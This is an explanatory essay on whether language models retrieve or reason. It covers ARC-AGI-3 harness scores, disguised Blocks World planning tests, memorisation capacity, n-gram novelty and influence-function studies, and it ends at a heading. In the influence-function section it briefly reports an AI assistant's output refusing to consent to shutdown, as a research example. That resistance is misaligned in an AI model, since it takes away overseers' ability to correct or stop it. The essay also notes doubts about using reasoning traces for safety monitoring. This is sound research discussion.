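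ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, did change the format. It uses turn-based games without instructions, in which the player must explore, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. The best score at launch was 0.50%, although Knoop had put the top scores on ARC-AGI-2 at 40–50% by December 2025. We would expect this gap if the coverage explanation were right.

It did not last long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the following scores from September 2026 on a set of unpublished games. The two columns are for different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

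| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Only scores from the same harness are comparable. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold gain for that model to retained reasoning and condensed histories. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning the different harnesses.

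That article's headline goes too far, though. The adapter gives the model a better memory of its own work, but the model still has to discover the rules. Even 62.7% on the Standard harness is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models are helpless when a task has no direct equivalent in their training data.

The bottom row complicates Chollet's explanation of success. With reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% using the adapter, though its score should have fallen sharply if deliberate reasoning supplied all the recombination. This suggests that a model can adapt to a new game without long reasoning before each move. It doesn't show that a single pass through the network was enough, because the model played over many turns and could use the record of its moves and their results. It is unclear why Astra did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning on the Standard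 harness.

ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI systems, even on games that both solved. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. The number of actions measures how much experience with the game a player needs, not computing cost, so this result addresses only part of Chollet's complaint about o3's efficiency.

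Astra also invented a compact notation for tracking objects and planning moves. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added rules for combat and modelled the moving guards. This is very close to building a new program on the spot. The best open-source entry up to June 2026, which won the first milestone prize from ARC Prize (2026), also worked this way, using a small language model that wrote and ran Python as it played. Chollet can claim some credit because he had long argued that AI systems needed to synthesise programs, although language models are now doing the synthesis.

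ARC Prize's post on Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, describes the result as meaningful progress towards generalisation but says that Astra is not artificial general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports similar doubts and the objection that rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter. These are good reasons not to treat the benchmark as a test of general intelligence, but they don't support the prediction that a language model would fail at unfamiliar puzzles. Defending that prediction would require evidence that OpenAI had trained Astra on very similar games.

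### Extrapolation that the prompt directs

Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025), in *Construction Grammar Evidence for How LLMs Use Context-Directed Extrapolation to Solve Tasks*, defend a view that sounds like the opposite of Chollet's. They say that a language model extrapolates from its training priors, the expectations it acquired in training, in a direction set by the context. The context is a set of examples in the prompt for a base model, and the prompt itself for a model trained to follow instructions. They place their view between the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", which merely recombine familiar text, and the claim that general intelligence is emerging in them. They think the models can do more than recombine familiar text but lack the scalable, general-purpose reasoning of people.

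Their evidence comes from Construction Grammar, a theory that speakers learn patterns with their own meaning. Anyone who knows the pattern behind "she pushed the napkin off the table" can understand "she sneezed the napkin off the table", although "sneeze" rarely takes an object. Linguists can use such patterns to build sentences that are new in a controlled way, to test whether a model has learned the pattern or only its common instances.

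The two accounts use different words but largely agree. In both, the prompt selects something that training has stored, and performance depends on how well training covered it. Chollet expects less of models beyond that coverage, whereas Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial expect them to get some way past it. They also propose judging models relative to how common the relevant priors are in the training data. This would provide the separate measure of coverage that the dispute over ARC-AGI-2 lacks, if researchers can decide which priors are relevant before they see the scores.

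### A C compiler in Rust

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, applied the idea to a much larger piece of work on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* in March 2026. Anthropic had used Claude to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Howard was responding to the claim that this was a clean-room implementation because Claude wrote it in the language Rust and had no access to the source code of existing compilers while it worked. He said Claude's training data contained those compilers many times over. He considered writing one in Rust to be style transfer, or interpolation between existing compilers and existing Rust code.

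Howard's best evidence is a design choice that Claude's compiler shares with LLVM, the software on which many compilers are built. He says that Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, now regards the choice as an error that no other compiler had repeated. A shared error is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct choice, just as identical wrong answers help teachers catch students who copy. If Howard's report is accurate, it is good evidence that this part of the design came from LLVM. It does not show how Claude produced the rest, and a human engineer who had studied LLVM closely might have repeated the choice too.

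The larger claim, that the compiler is an interpolation in a latent space, excludes nothing until someone specifies the space. Given two training examples, a and b, and any other point c in a space with at least two dimensions, some smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves a and b in place and moves c to the midpoint between them. (This can fail on a line, where such a change cannot alter which point lies between the other two.) So for any program Claude might have written, some representation places it halfway between a compiler and a piece of Rust code. The model's own internal representations would be the natural choice of space, but Howard's argument includes no measurement of them.

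Calling the work recombination doesn't set Claude apart from people either. Howard allows that it may count as "compositional creativity", which combines existing ideas, and most human compiler writers also combine known techniques. He thinks language models are bad at moving outside their training distribution. He says he sees this daily in his research, when a model that has been very clever suddenly fails to grasp basic premises. But this explanation is circular, because he identifies the edge of the distribution by the failure it is meant to explain. A model might also fail because the prompt left out something that Howard knew and the model had no way to find out.

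Howard's best answer would be to predict how performance will change instead of relying on "between". Someone could invent several programming languages of similar size, each sharing fewer features with existing languages than the last, and ask a model to write a compiler for each from an equally complete specification and set of tests. If the model depends on existing compilers as heavily as Howard thinks, its success should fall steeply as the languages become less familiar, and it should copy design choices from existing compilers where they no longer make sense. If it has a general ability to engineer compilers, the decline should be much gentler. Chollet made a prediction of this kind with the first ARC-AGI, and it held for base models through GPT-4.5, whereas Howard explained the compiler only after it was finished.

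## Approximate retrieval and the planning experiments

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, tested his deflationary account of language models on problems that his group had altered so that a system relying on retrieval would fail. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". They predict each token from the tokens before it, so he describes GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, as roughly a 3001-gram model. This can only be an analogy, because almost every context of 3,000 tokens is new and a table of counts would have no entry for it.

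Kambhampati uses approximate retrieval to explain both novel and false output, because a model that rebuilds its completions also mixes pieces of its training text. This mixing can produce an original poem or a citation to a book that doesn't exist. For the same reason, a model is not guaranteed to reproduce even a text that appeared many times in its training data.

### Two separate claims

Kambhampati claims that language models produce plans by approximate retrieval, not by reasoning. He also claims that something outside the model must check a plan before anyone relies on it. Neither claim implies the other. A system that reasons but sometimes makes mistakes would still need its plans checked, and a system that retrieved plans from a complete table of correct ones would not.

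His definition of reasoning connects the two. He values spotting patterns, but he counts it as reasoning only if the solver can also establish from first principles that the hunch is correct. By this standard, a high score can never show that a model reasons, and much human problem-solving would not count as reasoning either. His experiments test whether a model's success depends on familiar wording, which is a narrower and more useful question.

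Kambhampati also separates knowledge about planning from planning itself. A model that suggests booking a venue and then sending invitations has knowledge of how weddings usually go. To produce a plan that someone can carry out exactly as written, it must also make sure that no step undoes something a later step needs.

### Blocks World under other names

In Blocks World, a standard test problem in planning research, a hand moves one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Suppose blocks A and B are on the table, block C is on A, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six steps: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. A solver that puts A on B as soon as A is free achieves half the goal but then has to undo this step, because the hand cannot lift B with A on top.

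Three blocks can form 13 arrangements, ignoring where the towers stand on the table. That makes 156 pairs of a start and a different goal, and a large corpus could contain them all. Ten blocks can form about 59 million arrangements, which give about 3.5 quadrillion pairs, so looking up whole plans stops working as quickly as blocks are added as looking up answers does for sums.

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, renamed the actions and facts in Blocks World without changing its logic. In their Mystery Blocks World, "pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", a block being on the table became "planet", and an empty hand became "harmony". The prompt still gave all the rules in the new vocabulary. Another version used random strings of letters and digits as names. Drew McDermott had introduced this kind of renaming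 at the International Planning Competition in 1998, to check that the competing programs did not depend on knowing the problem. Renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, which searches through sequences of actions using only the formal rules, but a retriever that finds plans by their wording should fail.

The table shows how many problems each model solved out of 600, all with three to five blocks. The figures for reasoning models come from later tests by the same group, in Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati's *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) and Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam's *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (2025). The first three models had one worked example in the prompt, and the other two had none.

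| Model | Plain names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 582 | 256 | – |

GPT-4 solved about a third of the plain problems and very few of the disguised ones, as Kambhampati's account predicts. Without a worked example, it solved 210 plain problems, one problem disguised with misleading names, and none disguised with random strings.

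GPT-4's plans also looked like approximate copies. Valmeekam and colleagues gave them to LPG, a program that repairs flawed plans. LPG took 8.9 search steps on average when it started from GPT-4's plan and 15.8 when it started from an empty one, although some of this reduction came from plans that were already correct. When the problems used misleading names, LPG took 16.1 steps from GPT-4's plan, so the plan did not help.

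OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was an exception to this pattern, solving nearly all the plain problems and over half of those with misleading names. It also solved 37% of the problems disguised with random strings, a disguise it could not have seen in training because the group had generated new strings. But it did much worse on larger problems, solving only 24% of 110 plain problems that had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues noted that an apparent cap on its intermediate text may have lowered its scores.

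### Up to 477 blocks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set much harder problems. They took eight planning domains from a 2023 competition and generated 45 new tasks in each. Besides Blocks World, the domains include the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Miconic, in which a lift delivers passengers to their floors. The Blocks World tasks have between 5 and 477 blocks, and some plans have more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt per task, without tools, and the program VAL checked the plans. For the disguised version, they replaced all the names with random strings. Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner that won one track of the competition, had 30 minutes per task.

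| System | All 360 tasks, plain | All 360 tasks, disguised | Blocks World (45), plain | Blocks World (45), disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

The gap has almost closed for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, which solved 6% fewer disguised tasks than plain ones. GPT-5 solved 26% fewer and DeepSeek-R1 41% fewer. The models had only one attempt per task, so some of the small differences may be due to chance, and Gemini 3 Pro did better on disguised Blocks World than on the plain version. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more intermediate text for the disguised tasks than for the plain ones.

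These totals cover the whole range of sizes, so they don't show whether the gap widens as problems grow. DeepSeek-R1's results suggest it can. On problems with three to five blocks, it solved 44% as many with misleading names as with plain ones. In the harder set, it solved 3 disguised Blocks World tasks and 19 plain ones, though the prompts and the type of disguise also differed between the two sets.

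A disguise can also fail to hide the problem. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's intermediate text and found that it consistently identified four of the domains, including Blocks World and Sokoban, from their structure alone, but never identified the other four. If its success came from recognising a domain and retrieving familiar solutions, the disguise should have reduced its score less in the domains it recognised. Its score fell from 104 to 97 solved tasks in those four domains (7%) and from 141 to 134 in the others (5%). *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) disguises names with labels such as "pred7" and "act3", but its printed prompt still introduces the rules with the comment "Blocks planning domain".

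In Blocks World, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the goal arrangement from scratch. This well-known method works for any number of blocks, though it wastes moves when part of a tower is already correct. Gemini may well have retrieved the method from its training data, but it still had to apply the method to an arrangement it had never seen and keep track of where the blocks were. Even if the method was retrieved, that would not limit the size of problem it can solve.

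*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro found plans close to the shortest possible, both in Blocks World and in graph-rewriting problems, and maintained this performance when the problems were disguised. The recipe would not explain this result, which the paper presents as strong evidence of reasoning about the structure of the problem. The amount of intermediate text also grew in proportion to the number of logical steps, as one would expect if the model worked through them one at a time.

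### Checking plans from outside

Kambhampati's claim that plans need an outside check has held up better than his claim about how models produce them. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 retry planning problems it had got wrong, using VAL, a plan-checking program, to point out the errors in each plan. With up to 15 retries per problem, GPT-4 solved 41 of 50 Blocks World problems and 35 of 50 package-delivery problems, but only 5 of 50 Mystery Blocks World problems. Some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts rather than VAL's feedback.

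Kambhampati calls this arrangement LLM-Modulo. The language model proposes plans, and a verifier that works from the formal rules rejects any that fail. The verifier alone guarantees that accepted plans satisfy the rules, so the guarantee holds however the model produces them. The main limitation is that someone has to write down the rules, which is easy for stacking blocks but very hard for planning a wedding.

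Supporters of having a model check its own plans argue that it is often easier to verify a solution than to find one. Kambhampati replies that this does not matter if the model is guessing both times. He cites two studies from his group in which GPT-4-era models performed worse when they checked themselves, because they accepted wrong solutions and rejected right ones. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) argues that self-checking can improve plans, using Blocks World and a version of it with misleading names. Even if it does, self-checking cannot guarantee that the plan the model accepts is correct.

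Reasoning models still need an external verifier. The group gave o1-preview 100 Blocks World problems with impossible goals. It correctly called 27 unsolvable and produced full plans for 54, all of which had to be wrong. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that adding an external verifier to o1 models improved their performance and guaranteed that the combined system's output was correct.

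Corrêa and colleagues reject the view that language models cannot plan, but they too discarded every plan that VAL found invalid. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 plain tasks and Scorpion Maidu failed on 126. When a classical planner like Scorpion Maidu fails, it returns no plan, whereas a language model may return a wrong plan that looks right. The planner also runs on a single processor core and typically needs only seconds for the tasks it solves, while the language models use orders of magnitude more energy.

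### Compiling reasoning into retrieval

Kambhampati's account of how the models work has changed as the models have. In 2024, he and his co-authors wrote that o1 seemed to have been trained as "an approximate reasoner", unlike the approximate retrievers before it. A year later, he and his colleagues described the training of reasoning models as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". A verifier identifies which of the model's solutions have correct final answers, and training makes those solutions more likely, until the model often produces a correct answer without the verifier. They wrote that it was still unsettled whether such models had moved beyond approximate retrieval.

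In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that what language models do is "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching.

Kambhampati had made a similar argument about fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. He argues that it only turns planning into retrieval from memory. His group fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 solved Blocks World problems, and it then solved 122 of the 600 test problems. But people also memorise the results of reasoning, and this does not by itself limit what they can work out, as with the child who adds from memorised one-digit sums.

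Kambhampati proposes a limit called the inference horizon, which is the number of steps that training has prepared the model to follow. This could be a good test if someone stated a particular model's horizon in advance. The horizon would have to be long in at least one case, since GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps in the Miconic lift domain. But that domain is repetitive, and a solver can solve its problems by serving one passenger at a time.

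He extends this account to the intermediate text that reasoning models write, comparing it to mumbling words to jog one's memory, where the words help bring up the right answer whatever they appear to mean. Kambhampati and colleagues studied small models that other researchers had trained on step-by-step records of search algorithms. Much of what these models wrote broke the algorithm's rules, even when the final answer was right. According to Quanta Magazine, his lab also found in 2025 that replacing correct records with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not harm performance on a formal reasoning task.

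*Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same group, warns against relying on intermediate text to monitor safety in critical uses until there is better evidence that the text corresponds to the model's internal computations. The group's 2026 position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, claims only that the text can have a meaning people can interpret, but doesn't have to. It also suggests that the length of the text may reflect the work of bringing a problem closer to the training data, and not necessarily how hard the problem is. If so, one would expect Gemini to produce extra text on disguised tasks whether it was retrieving or reasoning.

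Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that his company's model reasons as a human would, and pointed to a chain of thought that OpenAI had released. That document was a rewritten summary, and Kambhampati's objection applies to this kind of evidence. But Kambhampati's findings don't show that models are retrieving answers, either. A model that solves a problem after writing nonsense can't have relied on the meaning of that text, but it could still be reasoning in some other way. The researchers Quanta interviewed also accepted that negative results, especially from small open models, may not apply to the leading models.

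Doubts about whether intermediate text reflects what the network computes also weaken one argument against Kambhampati. Because Gemini's text never identified four of the domains, Corrêa and colleagues inferred that Gemini had not recognised them, but it may have done so without naming them.

### Whether the disguise is fair

New names would probably make Blocks World harder for people too, because words such as "attack" and "feast" suggest the wrong things and random strings are hard to keep in mind. Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 people one problem each with the original names, and 39 produced a valid plan. They report no human results for the disguised versions, so we can't compare GPT-4's sharp drop in accuracy on those versions with human performance.

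A person with pen and paper could solve this problem by writing a dictionary, translating the problem into blocks, solving it and translating the plan back. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 the dictionary for Mystery Blocks World, and its score rose only to 10%. They had expected a model that could combine reasoning steps to improve much more. But GPT-4's developers had not trained it to write long intermediate work, and a person who had to translate everything mentally might fail too. Reasoning models, which can write out such work, did much better even without a dictionary. GPT-4's failure may therefore reflect a lack of working space as well as a dependence on familiar wording.

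Success on the test is more informative, because a model that solves the disguised problems cannot be relying on the names.

### How approximate is approximate

Approximate retrieval also needs a measure of closeness fixed in advance. If closeness means similar wording, disguised Blocks World is far from anything in the training data, so the account correctly predicts that GPT-4 will fail but wrongly predicts that Gemini 3.1 Pro will too. If it means similar logical structure, a disguised problem is exactly as close to the training data as the plain version, and the account is consistent with Gemini's success but gives no reason for GPT-4 to fail. Kambhampati's 2024 argument relied on similarity of wording. Extending it to the newest models requires using similarity of structure instead, or some mixture of the two that he has not specified.

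The version based on structure is still open, because Corrêa and colleagues generated new tasks but took the domains from a public competition. Training data could include the rules of those domains and solutions to other tasks in them. Researchers could test this version by generating domains at random and measuring how far each one is from the published domains. The distance would be the number of preconditions and effects that must change to turn one domain into the other. A retriever should do worse as that distance grows, even on problems that are equally easy for a classical planner.

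## Tracing model answers back to training documents

If a language model retrieves its answers, training must have stored them in its weights, and someone with access to the training data should be able to find their sources. Kambhampati inferred retrieval from how disguising problems affected models' answers, and did not look for these sources. Other researchers have measured how much a model can store, searched training data for the words it produces, and estimated which documents made an answer more likely.

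### How much fits in the weights

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training small models on random strings. These contain no pattern to learn, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorising them. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which comes to 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. If a trained model needs only 104 bits to encode a string, for example, it has stored the other 600. They added up the stored bits over the whole dataset and repeated this with larger datasets until the total levelled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter in models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters.

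At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits. Meta trained a Llama 3 model of this size on 15 trillion tokens, so it could hold about 0.002 bits per token. Storing text word for word takes far more. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) assumes that most tokens carry at least 1.8 bits that even the best models cannot predict. On that assumption, the model could store about 16 billion tokens, or one in a thousand of those it was trained on, and would have no room for anything else.

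This conclusion hardly depends on the exact capacity, and other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a figure of about 2 bits per parameter for facts, from Allen-Zhu and Li. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), their figure falls to 1 bit if the model sees each fact 100 times in training instead of 1,000. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter from experiments modelled on those of Morris and colleagues. Even if all 32 bits of each parameter held training text, the 8-billion-parameter model could hold less than 1% of its corpus.

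One token in a thousand is still sixteen billion tokens, enough to fill 160,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. A fact or formula also takes much less room than all the passages that state it. So the capacity limit rules out a model that stores its whole training corpus and looks things up in it, but not one that stores a small selection of texts and many compressed facts and methods.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on deduplicated real text. Once the dataset was large enough, the models completed training passages correctly about as often as unseen ones. A correct completion therefore doesn't prove that a model stored the passage, because the model might have completed it correctly without having seen it.

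### Books that some models hold almost whole

Ordinary training data contain many duplicates, and models can memorise some texts almost completely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of the first Harry Potter book. In books published after the Llama models were trained, the only memorised text the researchers found was copyright notices and popular quotations.

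These findings are compatible with the capacity limit. At 1.8 bits per token, a book of 100,000 tokens needs 180,000 bits, less than a millionth of what a 70-billion-parameter model could hold. The findings also show that averages can mislead. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books, even though the collection includes the two books it had memorised almost entirely.

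Cooper and colleagues had suspected that models would memorise popular books more, because other sources repeat their text, and the results fit this. Popularity can't be the only cause, because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, whereas models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorised 4% and 6%. The developers' training choices, including how thoroughly they remove duplicate text, probably explain part of the difference.

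### Searching for the words

To find out how much models copy in ordinary writing, Merrill and colleagues generated 500 documents from each of eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. They measured the share of n-grams (runs of n tokens) in these documents that did not occur in the models' training corpus of 334 billion tokens. For comparison, they did the same with Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the corpus was complete.

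| Length of run | New in text by the largest Pythia model | New in text by people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The model copied more than people did at lengths above four tokens, and slightly less at shorter lengths. Many of the long copied runs were software licences and standard code, including one of 64 tokens that occurs 45,000 times in the corpus. Larger models copied more than smaller ones. Copying also increased when decoding favoured the most likely tokens more strongly, and at one such setting only 71% of ten-token runs were new.

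The result of this comparison depends on which human text is used. *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding* (2026) searched an index of two million web documents for 13-token runs. It found 1.4% of the runs from GPT-2 small and 2.7% of the runs from human text that had been kept out of the index. This makes the model look more original than people, but the human text came from the same collection as the index, and such collections often contain repeated text. Merrill and colleagues used later writing instead because, in their corpus, a quarter of the documents set aside for testing shared a 50-token run with the training data.

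These results show that models don't usually write by copying long passages. They are consistent with approximate retrieval, which would produce new long sequences made of familiar short ones. An n-gram model that backs off to two or three tokens would also produce mostly new ten-token sequences. New wording can also repeat existing content, so *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compares model output with the pretraining corpus by meaning and counts a paraphrase as overlap.

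*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches for the sources of individual answers from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data are public. The tool uses an index called infini-gram to find the longest runs of text in an answer that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the runs that are long and contain unusual tokens, then shows documents that contain them. For the largest model, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

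In one example, OLMo solved a combinatorics problem from a 2024 American mathematics competition. OLMoTrace found one line of the solution, a calculation showing that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, word for word in data used to train the model after pretraining. The model could therefore have memorised the line. But a model that had learned the formula would write the same line without having seen it, and in either case it would still have to select this calculation for the problem. Liu and colleagues warn against reading a matching document as a cause of the answer.

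Exact matching can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that OLMoTrace did much worse at tracing longer pieces of copied code after someone had renamed the variables, because each new name breaks up the match.

### How influence functions work

A document can affect an answer without sharing any words with it. The direct test is to retrain the model without the document and see whether the answer changes, but doing this for every document would take far too much compute. Influence functions, a statistical technique that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, estimate the effect without retraining.

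The goal is to estimate how an answer would change if one document had slightly more weight in training. The first step is to calculate the direction in which learning from the document would push each of the model's parameters. The rest of the training data resists some of these changes more than others, so the second step adjusts the push to take account of this. The third step estimates how much the adjusted push would change the probability of the answer. As a formula, the influence of a document z is

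I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

where f is the log-probability of the answer, L(z) measures how badly the model predicts the document, and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the parameters. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction.

Suppose a model's only parameter is the number it predicts, and the loss is half the squared error. Training on 2, 4 and 9 sets the parameter to their mean, 5. H is 1, and the gradient for the example 9 is 5 − 9 = −4. Each example has a weight of one third, so a second copy of the 9 should raise the prediction by about 4/3, to 6.33. Retraining on 2, 4, 9 and 9 gives 6. The estimated change is in the right direction and roughly the right size, and in this model the estimate improves as the dataset grows and each example matters less.

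For a language model, H has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so researchers have to approximate it. They also calculate influence only at the end of training, whereas the path kernel, a related way to weight training examples, adds up contributions throughout training.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that many passages each contributed a little to a typical output, which suggests that the models were not reciting a few memorised sources. In larger models, the influential passages were related to the output more abstractly. One output they studied was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words with the refusal, such as "continue"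 and "existing", but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. In the largest model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay.

One finding by Grosse and colleagues fits a deflationary account better. A training passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When they reversed the order, the influence fell almost to zero. This looks more like learning which phrases follow which than learning a fact that the model can use in either direction.

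### Facts and procedures

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence functions to test whether models retrieve answers when they solve simple mathematical problems. The study covered two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the name and height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. For the reasoning questions, the smaller model did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved linear equations, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. For each question, the researchers ranked 5 million passages from the pretraining data (about 2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on the model's response.

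They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential passages for each question. For factual questions, they found the answer in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For reasoning questions, they found it only twice for the smaller model, both times with the steps in separate passages, and never for the larger.

The influential passages for slope questions often explained how to calculate a slope, with a formula or code. Such passages were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the smaller model's 20 slope questions and for all 20 of the larger model's. A passage that influenced one slope question tended to have a similar influence on the others, even though the questions used different numbers. Most factual questions showed no such correlation. On average, individual passages had less influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones.

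The missing answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because an answer can rank highly only if it is in the sample. When Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample for answers outside the top 500, they found individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions but a full answer for only one. For the slope and equation questions, they found only three steps in total. Many of the arithmetic steps were therefore available but had little influence, while the sample may have lacked the answers to the slope and equation questions. The slope formulas are better evidence because the researchers found them.

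Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may instead be retrieving their reasoning from passages so rare that the sample missed them, but consider this unlikely for such simple calculations. They also left out the data used to fine-tune the models after pretraining. OLMoTrace found its matching line of mathematics in that kind of data, though for a different model.

### Whether the estimates can be trusted

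Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. They attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the fact that a change in parameters need not produce a matching change in behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the measured effects of changing the training data.

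Ruis and colleagues tested their method by removing the documents it ranked most influential from a fine-tuning dataset and retraining the 7-billion-parameter model. The model's accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. This supports the method for fine-tuning, but the main results concern pretraining, where they couldn't run the same check.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a more controlled test with small models. They trained one model on the full data and another on the data without any sentence that had a particular property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact about two named things. This confirmed that the first model had learned the property from those sentences. They then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average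 but did not always have the property itself. They also cite Chang and colleagues, who found that one influence method was worse than a standard keyword search at finding passages that state a given fact.

Passages about slopes might therefore rank highly because they resemble the questions in vocabulary or layout. Ruis and colleagues tested this with control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and mostly found no correlation. However, they say the formatting of the steps explains some of the correlation between reasoning questions. The contrast between factual and reasoning questions is more reliable than any single ranking because the same method produced both results.

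Retraining a model without a suspected source avoids the estimates. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a small training corpus, and models still learned the construction from related ones, so they can't have been retrieving the removed phrases. But Sindlinger and colleagues also cite Oba and colleagues (2024), who inserted invented words into the training data and found that models learned how to use them from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

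### Answers, phrases or procedures

Models clearly retrieve some answers. Ruis and colleagues asked what year the Beinecke Library opened, which a model could not work out by reasoning without a stored fact. Models also retrieve phrases, but most are boilerplate or short runs of words of the kind that people also reuse. For simple mathematics, the evidence favours retrieval of procedures. This conclusion is tentative because the best evidence for it comes from two models, three kinds of problem and a disputed method.

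A stored procedure, unlike a stored answer, can work on cases that never occurred in training. The slope formula is one example, and the block-stacking method that Gemini used is another. But a model that depends on stored procedures should struggle with problems that need a method missing from the training data, even if the numbers are familiar. Tracing documents can suggest where a formula came from, but not how the model puts the right numbers into it and calculates the result.

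Searching documents will also miss part of what reasoning models learn, because reinforcement learning trains them on their own successful solutions. A method a reasoning model uses may come from its own earlier attempts, which are not in any document people collected for its training.

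## How closely n-gram rules match a transformer's predictions

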